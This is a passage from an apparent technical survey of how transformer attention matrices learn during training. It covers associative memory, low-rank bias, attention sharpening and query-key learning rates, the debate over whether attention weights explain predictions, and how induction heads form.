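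W_QK works the same way. In the earlier induction example, it paired the query "7" with a key for "the previous token was 7" and gave a score of 6. If the vectors for "1" and "7" have a dot product of 0.6, a query from "1" gives that key a score of 3.6. If the text also contains the matching key, "the previous token was 1", with a score of 6, and three other keys with scores of 0, the softmax gives the matching key 91% of the attention and the key for "7" 8%.

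Bietti and colleagues use random vectors, whose dot products have a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions. That is about 0.016 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 0.09 after a random projection into a 128-dimensional head. Embeddings in a trained model are not random, and those of related tokens overlap much more than random vectors do.

The stream also contains information that is irrelevant to a given association, such as position. Averaging over many examples removes much of it. If W starts at zero and maps stream vectors directly to predictions among N equally common tokens, the first step gives

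W = (η/N) Σ_k w_k (μ_k − μ)^T

where μ_k is the average stream vector when token k is correct and μ is the overall average. Any part of the stream that is the same on average for every correct token cancels. With enough data and dimensions, one step can therefore find the useful association and ignore position.

To test the memory view, Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer model on artificial text in which some characters had a different successor in each sequence. They froze the embeddings, the unembedding and most of the value and output matrices at random values, and replaced W_Q with the identity matrix. The remaining matrices learned to store the pairs needed to solve the task. Researchers have since confirmed parts of this account in models whose weights were all trained on natural text.

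### What the first updates contain

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what the matrices contain early in such training. Their model has several attention layers with one head each, a learned preference for certain distances between tokens, and no MLPs. Each layer has a single unrestricted matrix in place of W_Q and W_K. If the weights start near zero, the leading (largest) term of each early gradient depends only on statistics of the text.

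| Statistic | What it measures | Example from children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram map B | How often one token directly follows another | "truck" after "red" |
| Interchangeability map B^T B | How similar the tokens before two words are | "they" and "she" |
| Context map Φ | How often one token appears earlier in the text when another comes next | "pond" before "fish" |

For tokens a and b, the bigram entry is P(a) P(b|a) − P(a)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The second term subtracts what uniform guessing would predict.

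At the first step the heads write nothing, so only the output matrix learns, and it learns B. This gives the value matrices a useful error signal at the second step, and their leading term is Φ^T B^T. The attention matrices start to change only at the third step, once different positions have different values. After s steps, the leading terms of the output, value and attention matrices have grown roughly in proportion to sη, (sη)² and (sη)⁴, respectively.

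The value and output matrices together map an attended token through Φ^T B^T B. Attention to "pond" supports "fish", because "fish" often follows "pond", and also supports words that could replace "fish". This may be one origin of copying, because words tend to repeat and "fish" is among the tokens that the context map associates most strongly with "fish".

The attention matrix learns from the same map. For each token in the training text, the calculation scores every earlier token by how well it predicts the correct next token, subtracts the average score, and assigns the result to the pair of earlier and current tokens. A head therefore starts to attend to tokens that improve the prediction, given what its values currently write.

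Im and colleagues tested this on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between each type of matrix and its predicted form stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. Their theorem guarantees its error bounds for only about five of this run's roughly 3,200 steps. With a learning rate ten times as large, the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, and the similarities were still above 0.7 at the end.

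A close match does not mean that a matrix matters much at this stage. The researchers removed the leading term from one matrix at a time in the second model:

| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| One attention matrix | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| One value matrix | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

The attention matrices had learned the predicted pattern, but removing it hardly affected the model's predictions.

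### How long the pattern lasts in Pythia

Im and colleagues then looked for the same statistics in Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and many heads per layer. They fed each vocabulary token into the model on its own and recorded its vector at every layer. They used these vectors and the average W_QK of a layer's heads to build a token-by-token table of attention scores, and compared this table with the theory's prediction. They also compared the vectors leaving each layer with the predicted value term.

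Early in training, the match was very strong for the layer outputs at every layer, and for attention at every layer except the first. The weights then drifted away from the predicted form, starting with the earlier layers, but kept much of that form for a relatively long time.

The heads in layer 2 were the slowest to match the prediction. The heads in layer 13 diverged from each other soonest, which Im and colleagues interpret as early specialisation. The heads in layer 24 matched the prediction sooner than those in layer 2 and diverged from each other more slowly than those in layer 13.

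These comparisons are looser than the ones in the small model. They use covariance matrices, which capture whether the same tokens are similar in both tables. Two heads could group tokens in the same way and still connect the groups to different keys. Feeding in one token at a time also leaves out everything a layer computes from context.

### Frequent associations come first

Common tokens contribute more outer products, so the matrices learn about them sooner. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues prove this for a one-layer model that classifies texts as positive or negative, in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025). After one training step, each token's embedding has moved along the output direction in proportion to the number of times the token appears in positive texts minus the number of times it appears in negative ones.

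Suppose "great" appears 300 times in positive reviews and 100 times in negative ones, while "masterpiece" appears 50 times, always in positive reviews. The first step moves "great" four times as far as "masterpiece", although "masterpiece" is the more reliable sign of a positive review.

Models also learn simple statistics before ones that depend on context. Bietti and colleagues' model learned which characters usually follow each other before it learned the successors specific to each sequence. Its attention matrices learned nothing useful until the second layer's output matrix had learned its associations. Im and colleagues' model learned in the same order. In both models, a head can't learn where to attend until the values at different positions affect the loss differently.

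An experiment with optimisers suggests that the imbalance between common and rare associations slows the training of larger models. The widely used optimiser Adam rescales each entry of an update separately. Another optimiser, Muon, gives every singular direction of the update the same size, so a rare association can count as much as a common one. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model, using Muon for only some of its matrices.

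| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Values and outputs | 3.764 |
| Values, outputs and MLPs | 3.586 |
| All attention matrices and MLPs | 3.565 |

Muon helped the value and output matrices about five times as much as the query and key matrices, although both pairs have the same number of parameters. In a separate test of factual knowledge, Adam and Muon both learned common facts well, but Muon learned rare ones better. This supports the view that W_OV and the MLPs store associations. It doesn't show that W_QK stores none, because attention might depend on fewer, more common pairs that Adam already learns well.

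### When training favours low rank

Small initial weights push W_Q and W_K toward low rank. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyse a one-layer model that sorts texts into two classes. At first its attention is nearly uniform, and the value matrix and the MLP do almost all the learning. The value matrix aligns with a single direction, the difference between the summed token vectors of the two classes. Once these matrices settle, W_Q and W_K begin to grow:

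dW_Q/dt = W_K F^T,  dW_K/dt = W_Q F

Here F is the negative gradient for W_QK. If F stays constant, the part of each matrix along F's m-th singular direction grows like exp(σ_m t), where σ_m is that direction's singular value. With singular values of 2 and 1, the first direction grows 403-fold by time 3 and the second 20-fold. If the two start equal, the first is then about 400 times as strong as the second in the product W_QK. When one singular value of F is larger than all the others, W_Q and W_K both approach rank 1.

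The proof applies only while W_Q and W_K are small, because larger scores change F. Chen and Luo also trained a two-layer model on Wikipedia text, without layer normalisation, and saw the same order of events, with the value matrices settling first and the rank of the query and key matrices then falling sharply.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, also favours low rank. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that this happens because weight decay affects a product of two matrices differently from a single matrix. Suppose one direction of W_QK has strength s = ab, where a comes from W_Q and b from W_K. Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty on a² + b². For a given s, this penalty is smallest when a = b = √s, which makes it proportional to s. It therefore pulls weak and strong directions toward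 zero with equal force, and can reduce a weak one to zero. On a single matrix, the penalty is proportional to s², so the pull weakens as s shrinks.

The table shows the result for a simple regression problem in which the data favour five directions and the decay strength is 0.4.

| | Strengths of the five directions | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 5 |
| Decay on one matrix | 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 | 5 |
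| Decay on two matrices that multiply | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0 | 3 |

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two matrices converge exponentially fast to the factorization of their product with the smallest weight-decay penalty, so weight decay starts to favor low rank long before training ends. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger weight decay on the attention layers lowered the rank of both W_QK and W_OV. Perplexity changed little. With the MLP decay fixed at 0.1, it was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at the common setting of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

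In Llama 2 7B, W_Q and W_K are close to the balance the theory predicts, and so are W_V and W_O. This suggests that weight decay also pushed a full-size model toward lower rank, but measuring how much rank it removed would require training Llama 2 again without weight decay.

### How the spectra change during pretraining

In direct measurements, trained matrices have uneven singular values but usually don't collapse to a single direction. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters. The relative sizes of each matrix's singular values settled early (after about 1,000 steps in GPT-2 small), around the time the loss stopped falling quickly, while the weights kept changing. Zhang and Zhou's theory assumes matrices of nearly full rank, unlike Chen and Luo's result. Both can describe real training,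 because ordinary initial weights are large enough to leave many weak, random directions behind.

Stability was measured partly by cosine similarity, which can stay high even when a list of positive numbers changes considerably. For example, the lists (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25) have a cosine similarity of 0.91.

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (*Diffract*, 2026) saw more change when they examined individual heads over much longer training. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo 2 architecture on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and also examined the released model, which was trained on 4 trillion. After 20 billion tokens, the distribution of the heads' singular values had developed a smooth tail of large values. From 100 billion tokens onward, the distribution had isolated large values and several narrow peaks. The effective rank of some matrices also dropped well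 below that of the rest.

When Borodin and colleagues continued training a model on specialised data such as mathematics, the singular vectors changed, mostly those near the peaks, but the singular values stayed almost the same. Restoring the original singular values did not reduce the model's quality. A model can therefore learn a new subject by rotating its existing directions, and its singular values would not show the change.

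The matrices also differ by depth. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) reports that weights grow more in later layers, especially in W_Q and W_K. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that W_O gets larger and its strength concentrates in fewer directions with depth. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) finds that in models with 2.5 billion parameters, each head's W_K concentrates its strength in a few directions, though different heads still score tokens differently.

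A head can also use few directions even if its projection matrices aren't low-rank. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads that attend at a fixed distance in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their queries and keys lie almost along a single direction, although W_Q and W_K have much higher effective rank, because the token embeddings align with a nearly one-dimensional part of the matrices' input space. A matrix's rank therefore sets only an upper limit on how many directions a head uses.

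### From token statistics to learned features

The outer-product formulas hold at every step of plain gradient descent, in models of any size. But x_i and x_j are stream vectors, which change in a deep model as earlier layers learn. The theories avoid this problem by fixing the embeddings, starting from nearly zero weights, or studying only the first steps, when a stream vector contains little more than its token. Most full-size models are also trained with optimisers that rescale the gradient, so their updates are not exactly the sums of outer products that the formulas give.

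The subspaces that researchers find in large models often have no counterpart in token statistics. For example, Llama 3.1 used a subspace for the order of objects in the boxes task, but bigram and context counts don't predict that subspace or its rank. Chen and Luo's rank-1 result doesn't predict them either, because it describes only the strongest direction at the start of learning.

The theorem of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella comes closer, but it takes the features in a head's input as given. A theory of how heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to read the "correct answer" feature would also have to explain when earlier layers began to write that feature and why it was useful before any head could use it to select the answer.

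## Why does attention become sharp in some models and stay diffuse in others?

A head puts nearly all its attention on one position only if that position's score is far above the rest. The gap depends on which directions W_QK has learned and how large the matrix has grown. In simplified models, gradient descent widens the gap indefinitely, so attention would eventually concentrate on a single token. Actual training runs end well before that point, and how sharp attention has become by then depends partly on how fast W_OV learns.

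### Where endless training leads

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, study a layer with one query that sorts texts into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Its output for text i is

f_i = Σ_t α_it (v · x_it),  with α_it proportional to exp(p · k_it)

Training changes only p, the query for every text, while v stays fixed. Each token therefore has a fixed usefulness, y_i (v · x_it), and the loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the most useful token in each text. With finite scores, the other tokens always get some attention, so making p longer in the right direction always lowers the loss a little more.

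Many directions of p rank the right tokens highest. Under certain conditions, gradient descent approaches the one that solves

minimise ‖p‖  subject to  p · (k_i* − k_it) ≥ 1 for every text i and every other token t

Here k_i* is the key of the token to select in text i. A support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same kind of problem. The margin is the smallest difference between the selected token's score and any competitor's, and the solution has the largest margin of any p of the same length.

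Suppose a text contains three tokens with keys (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the first is the most useful. The solution is p = (1, 1). The direction (3, 1) also ranks the first token highest, but a vector of the same length as p in that direction gives it a smaller lead over the third.

| Length of p | Weight on token 1 with direction (1, 1) | Weight on token 1 with direction (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
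| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

When p is long, the strongest competing token gets most of the remaining attention, so the best direction for p is the one that suppresses that token most.

If each text has a single most useful token, the best p of length at most R approaches the max-margin direction as R grows. Gradient descent makes p grow without limit if all tokens except the best one are equally useful, but the theorem guarantees the max-margin direction only if there is a single training text. If the other tokens differ in usefulness, p can end up selecting a token that is more useful than its closest competitors but isn't the most useful in the text. The proof covers this case only if p starts out long and close to the final direction.

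Wu and colleagues drop the requirement about the starting point. After one training step that updates the embeddings, they train only p. They assume that each text contains exactly one token that appears only in texts of its class, and that all other tokens appear equally often in both classes. Under these assumptions, p grows without limit. If its direction converges, the limit is a max-margin direction that selects all the class-specific tokens, though some irrelevant tokens may tie with them. The proof requires embeddings with more than 10^44 dimensions, even for two texts of two tokens each. Models trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews still showed a similar pattern, with higher attention scores for tokens more closely associated with one class.

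Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 400 passes through its data. The attention in its last layer narrowed from a random spread to a few patches of the image while W_QK kept growing. This fits the theory but doesn't show that one change caused the other.

Attention approaches its limit slowly because the gradient shrinks as attention sharpens. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a max-margin result for a minimal model of the induction circuit, in which the correct token's lead grows like half the logarithm of training time. Increasing the lead by 1 therefore multiplies the training time needed by about 7.4. Rescaling every gradient to the same length speeds up convergence, and *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (2024) analyses this method and another adaptive step size.

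### Two ways to lower the same loss

With v fixed, a model can lower its loss only by changing its attention. A real model can also enlarge W_OV, so that even a little attention to the right token has a large effect on the logits. Tarzanagh and colleagues consider training v and p together, but analyse the best solution at each size limit instead of the path gradient descent takes.

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) follows that path for a one-layer model without MLPs. Each text belongs to one of M classes, and its class determines the next token. Texts in one class might begin "cat sat on the" or "cat ate on the", while texts in another might begin "dog sat on the". "Cat" and "dog" are relevant tokens, while "sat", "ate" and "on" are common to all classes.

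They assume that the vectors of relevant tokens are at right angles to each other and to those of the common tokens, whose average is zero. If both matrices start at zero, W_OV and W_QK then keep fixed directions throughout training, and only their sizes, μ_OV and μ_QK, change:

dμ_OV/dt = η_OV α / (b E)

dμ_QK/dt = η_QK (M − 1) α (1 − α) μ_OV / (M b² E)

Here η_OV and η_QK are the two learning rates, and b is the number of different relevant tokens in each class. The total attention on relevant tokens is α, and E grows with the model's confidence:

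α = m exp(μ_QK) / (m exp(μ_QK) + n),  E = exp(α μ_OV) + M − 1

A text has m positions with relevant tokens and n with common ones.

As the model becomes confident, E slows the growth of both μ_OV and μ_QK, and μ_OV grows only like log t. The equation for μ_QK contains μ_OV as an extra factor because W_QK starts to learn only once W_OV has learned something, so μ_QK grows like r log² t, where r = η_QK/η_OV. This rate holds only while α stays clearly below 1, because as α approaches 1, the factor 1 − α slows the growth.

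Dividing the second equation by the first removes both E and time. The result integrates to

(m/n)(exp(μ_QK) − 1) + μ_QK = r (M − 1) μ_OV² / (2Mb)

The loss depends only on the product α μ_OV, so we can work out how models with different values of r reach the same loss. The table uses a loss of 0.01 and sizes that Vashisht and Ramaswamy simulated (m = 5, n = 50, b = 50, M = 5). At the start, 9% of the attention is on relevant tokens.

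| r | Attention on relevant tokens | μ_OV | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 54 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 36% | 17 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 96% | 6.2 | 6.0 |

All three models predict equally well. The first relies on a large W_OV and its attention has hardly changed, while the last has a small W_OV and attends almost entirely to relevant tokens.

In these equations, attention eventually approaches 100% for any r, but the share left on common tokens shrinks only like 1/(r log² t). Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps would have to continue to about 300 million to halve that share. By then the loss would be so small that the difference would hardly matter.

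An earlier analysis of similar data, *Scan and Snap* (2023), assumes that W_OV learns faster than W_QK. In that analysis, attention gradually moves to distinctive tokens that often occur with the query. Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't end up entirely on one token.

### Two matrices learn differently from one

The equations treat W_QK and W_OV as single matrices, whereas real heads train each as a product. Consider one direction of W_OV with strength s = ab, where a comes from W_O and b from W_V. Suppose a and b are equal, and let g be the speed at which s would change if it were a single parameter. Then

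ds/dt = (a² + b²) g = 2sg

A direction of strength 0.1 changes a fifth as fast as it would in a merged matrix, and one of strength 10 changes 20 times as fast as it would in a merged matrix. Vashisht and Ramaswamy derive the general matrix version, which holds if the two factors start balanced. Factorising a circuit is therefore similar to giving it a learning rate that rises as the circuit grows.

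If W_OV is factorised, it can bring the loss close to zero before attention has sharpened. Vashisht and Ramaswamy measured this by holding attention fixed and training only the output side. With factorised matrices, the loss came close to zero when 20% of the attention was on relevant tokens, and raising that share above 40% helped little. With a merged matrix, raising the share kept lowering the loss over a much wider range.

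They then trained all four combinations of factorised and merged circuits with equal learning rates until the loss was below 0.001. The two versions with a merged W_OV mostly attended to relevant tokens. The version with both circuits factorised, as in an ordinary transformer, got many answers right with little attention on those tokens. Raising the query-key learning rate sharpened attention in every version.

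Factorising W_QK into separate query and key matrices also affects which directions it uses. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, show that this biases training toward the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. Earlier work had found that training a single merged matrix is biased toward the smallest sum of squared singular values. Suppose two directions with strengths β_1 and β_2 can both help the right token, and the margin constraint is β_1 + 0.8β_2 ≥ 1. A merged matrix would tend toward strengths of 0.61 and 0.49, while separate matrices would tend toward 1 and 0. Separate matrices therefore tend toward low rank even without weight decay. The proof assumes that the matrices are diagonal or start out aligned with the data, that the prediction vector is fixed, and that training converges in direction.

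### Raising the query-key learning rate

Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested the role of r on three language datasets with labels for the relevant tokens. They multiplied the learning rate of only the query and key matrices. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least half of the attention fell on relevant tokens, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Query-key rate | Cases with concentrated attention | Test performance |
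|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | × 20 | 12.65% → 42.95% | F1 56.11 → 56.86 |
| Subject–verb agreement | × 100 | 41.67% → 76.85% | accuracy 92.43% → 93.41% |
| HateXplain (classifying hate speech) | × 30 | 0% → 43.5% | accuracy 55.74% → 56.90% |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Test performance on SQuAD and HateXplain differs only within the uncertainty, so better predictions can't explain the much sharper attention.

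The effect is smaller by some other measures. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy combined attention across all six layers of the SQuAD model, the average share on relevant tokens rose only from 6% to 10%. On HateXplain, the share rose from 0% to 43.5% in the one-layer model, but only from 4.5% to 9.9% in a two-layer model and from 8.9% to 12.9% in a four-layer one. Deeper models can compensate in other ways, since a later layer can pick up information that earlier layers have already moved.

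The experiments also don't separate the effect of r from that of the absolute speed of query-key learning, because raising the query-key rate increases both. Slowing W_OV instead, or speeding up every matrix equally, would help distinguish them. The experiments mostly used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates, so the equations for plain gradient descent predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

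### Do attention weights explain predictions?

If models with the same accuracy can attend so differently, an attention map may be weak evidence of why a model made a prediction. Researchers were arguing about this years before anyone studied learning rates as a cause of the difference.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which read a text token by token, with one attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets.

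A model judged one film review negative and gave its highest attention to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Part of the trouble is that a recurrent network's state at "was" can contain information about the whole review. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average correlations with gradient-based importance were between 0.48 and 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent network. Residual streams in deep transformers also mix information from many tokens, so the same caution applies to them.

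Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. They also showed that attention was barely needed for some of the tasks. On a news dataset, making the weights uniform lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, which helps explain why shuffling them made little difference.

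Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. The models did so, but their attention could not be moved as far from the original as in the text-by-text search. To test whether the new attention weights were equally good explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to weight the words in a simple network that saw each word without its context.

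| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes records | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights carried information about which words matter. On a fourth dataset, of anaemia records, the imitator's weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a few highly indicative words that are hard to avoid. They conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible to a reader.

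The learning-rate results partly support both positions. Accuracy does not determine attention, as Jain and Wallace argued. But a given model's attention isn't arbitrary, because W_OV was learned alongside it. Weights of 11% and 96% on relevant tokens can each suit the W_OV learned with them, and swapping them would change the logits considerably.

The main mistake in reading attention weights is ignoring W_OV. In the simplified model, W_OV maps every common token to zero, so relevant tokens supply the entire output even when common tokens get 89% of the attention.

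*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each position's weighted contribution, α_ij W_OV x_j, instead of the weight alone. This measure would give the same explanation for the sharp and diffuse versions of the simplified model. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) finds that tokens that receive little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. The length of v_j depends on the head's arbitrary coordinates, so the length of W_O v_j is the safer measure, although it doesn't show which logits the contribution raises.

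Sharper attention made the weights more faithful by one test. Vashisht and Ramaswamy removed the tokens with the most attention and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. With sharper attention, the drop grew from 0.38 to 0.53 on SQuAD, from 0.24 to 0.30 on subject–verb agreement and from 0.40 to 0.48 on HateXplain. They did not rank tokens by weighted contribution, which might have shown that the diffuse models already relied on the same tokens. They caution against using sharper attention alone as an explanation when the stakes are high.

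*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how this dispute led researchers to intervene on heads directly. Kadem and Zheng consider attention maps useful for suggesting hypotheses, but they think interventions are necessary to test them.

### When attention becomes too sharp

Very large attention scores can destabilise training. *QUEST* (2026) describes how query and key vectors can make each other grow longer until attention collapses onto a few tokens. A longer query sharpens attention at its own position, and a longer key receives more attention from every query that points in a similar direction. Long keys also produce larger query gradients, which can make the queries longer.

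A common remedy is query-key normalisation, which rescales both vectors before comparing them. In the version that *IMU-1* (2026) uses, the score is

s_ij = γ (q_i / RMS(q_i)) · (k_j / RMS(k_j))

RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries, and γ is a learned number. Because the queries and keys are normalised, growth in W_Q or W_K no longer enlarges the score, which can't exceed γ d_k in size. With 128 dimensions and γ = 1, the gap between scores can still be many times the 11.5 needed for one token among a thousand to receive 99% of the attention. The head can therefore still be very sharp, but it becomes so by aligning the directions of its queries and keys or by raising γ.

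Some growth may continue through the learned factors. In a test of *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose ever more slowly and then levelled off. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for predicting entries in tables, attention scales grew without normalisation until the gradients and the loss suddenly jumped. With normalisation, by contrast, the loss stayed nearly constant, although the learned factors in one layer kept growing. Its developers point out that some heads may benefit from focusing on a few relevant rows, so growth isn't always a fault.

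Normalisation also has to apply to each head separately. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained with the Muon optimiser in which scores kept growing even though each layer normalised its queries and keys. That normalisation limited only the total size across all the heads, so the queries and keys in some heads could still grow while those in others shrank. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

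*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) instead sets separate learning rates for different parameters, to limit how much each training step can change the scores. The query-key learning rate therefore affects stability as well as sharpness. Vashisht and Ramaswamy sharpened attention with rates 20 to 100 times the normal ones, but in models of at most six layers. Such rates might make training unstable in a much larger model.

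## How do induction heads form during training?

An induction head works only together with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so gradient descent has to learn both. The previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, but this mark doesn't reduce the loss until a later head uses it, and the later head has nothing to match until the mark exists. Even a perfect match doesn't help until the later head's OV circuit copies the token at the matched position.

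The deadlock isn't complete, because untrained heads attend almost evenly to everything. In the earlier sequence "7 K 2 Q 7", an untrained first-layer head marks each position with the average of all the tokens so far. The mark is one half "7" at "K", one third at "2" and one quarter at "Q". A later head that matches "7" would attend slightly more to "K" than to "2" or "Q", but more still to the first "7". This signal is weak and partly wrong, but training can start from it.

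### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and they measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with that at the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion training tokens, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 lower, and the difference stayed about the same for the rest of training in models of very different sizes.

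Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes. After the change, models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

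Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads supply most in-context learning, and they rated their own evidence for this:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium | medium | medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium | medium | weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | not tested |

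The change to the architecture removes the need for a previous-token head. Each key becomes a mixture of the current position's key and the one before it:

k_j ← σ(a) k_j + (1 − σ(a)) k_(j−1)

where a is a learned number for each head and σ(a) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

For large models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, and Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each of these models. They also point out that models might be learning to compose heads in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, removing heads from a finished model shows that the model needs them at that checkpoint, but not that their formation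 caused in-context learning to develop.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain the suddenness with a toy model in which several parts have to work together. In its simplest form, the parts have strengths a, b and c, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Then

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and b and c follow the same pattern. While b and c are small, a hardly grows. The table shows how long the product takes to reach 0.5 if each part starts at 0.01, except those fixed at 1.

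| Parts fixed at 1 | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| One | 4.6 |
| Two | 0.7 |

When no part is held fixed, the product stays below 0.1 until time 98 and then passes 0.5 about one unit later. This abrupt rise comes from the interaction between the parts.

To look for such parts in a real circuit, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer model without MLPs on short sequences. Each sequence contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third that matched one of them. The labels changed randomly between sequences, so the model couldn't memorise them. For a long time, the model chose between the two labels in the sequence with only 50% accuracy. Then its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

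They repeated the training with some activations held at ideal values from the first step, a method they call clamping. These runs used only one second-layer head.

| Held at ideal values | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a change over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| The previous-token mark | matching and copying | plateau, then a change over about 75,000 steps |
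| Copying | the mark and matching | short plateau, then a change over about 50,000 steps |
| The mark and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
| The mark and matching | copying | smooth |

The circuit therefore has three parts that delay each other: writing the mark, matching it and copying the result. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part. Clamping changes training itself, so it gives stronger evidence than watching a measure rise before the loss falls.

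The relative difficulty of the parts may differ in language models. Copying a label in this task helps little without the match, but words tend to recur in ordinary text, so copying there helps even when attention is imprecise. A language model can therefore learn to copy long before it has an induction head.

### Which part comes first?

In the model of Bietti and colleagues, the second layer's output matrix is learned before the two matrices that control attention. To study this order in more detail, the researchers trained only these three matrices and froze one or more of them for the first 300 steps.

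The output matrix could learn its associations even with uniform attention. In the training data, certain trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, its correct successor was always somewhere in the preceding text, while other characters were no more common there than usual. Over many sequences, this difference was enough for the matrix to link each attended character to itself as an output. The predictions were still poor, because the model had not yet learned which character to attend to.

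Learning the matching matrix before the previous-token head's matrix was easier than the reverse, but training both together worked better still. The previous-token head learned its pattern much faster at the first 64 positions than at later ones, probably because triggers usually first occur early in a sequence. Bietti and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setup, that three gradient steps can build the circuit if the first updates the copying matrix, the second the matching matrix and the third the previous-token head's matrix.

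Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that if the weights of a simplified two-layer model all start at zero, they can move in only 19 directions during training, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these directions were enough to form the circuit, one for the mark, one for the match and one for copying. Training only three numbers, one for each direction, produced the circuit slightly faster than training all the weights.

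The three numbers always emerge in the same order. Copying again comes first. The matching number can change next, and the mark comes last because it has no effect until there is some matching. The time until the whole circuit emerges grows with the square of the context length.

### A proof, step by step

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that training produces a version of the induction circuit and brings the loss close to its minimum. Each sequence in their task follows its own random table π, where π(b|a) is the probability that symbol b comes after symbol a. The model must predict the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Its induction head averages over all those successors instead of choosing one.

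In the simplified model, the first layer has a score for every pair of positions, and the second has a score for every pair of symbols. The first layer's scores start at zero. In the second layer, the model assumes that each symbol starts with a small score β_0 for matching itself. This allows the first layer to start learning, because its gradient is proportional to β_0.

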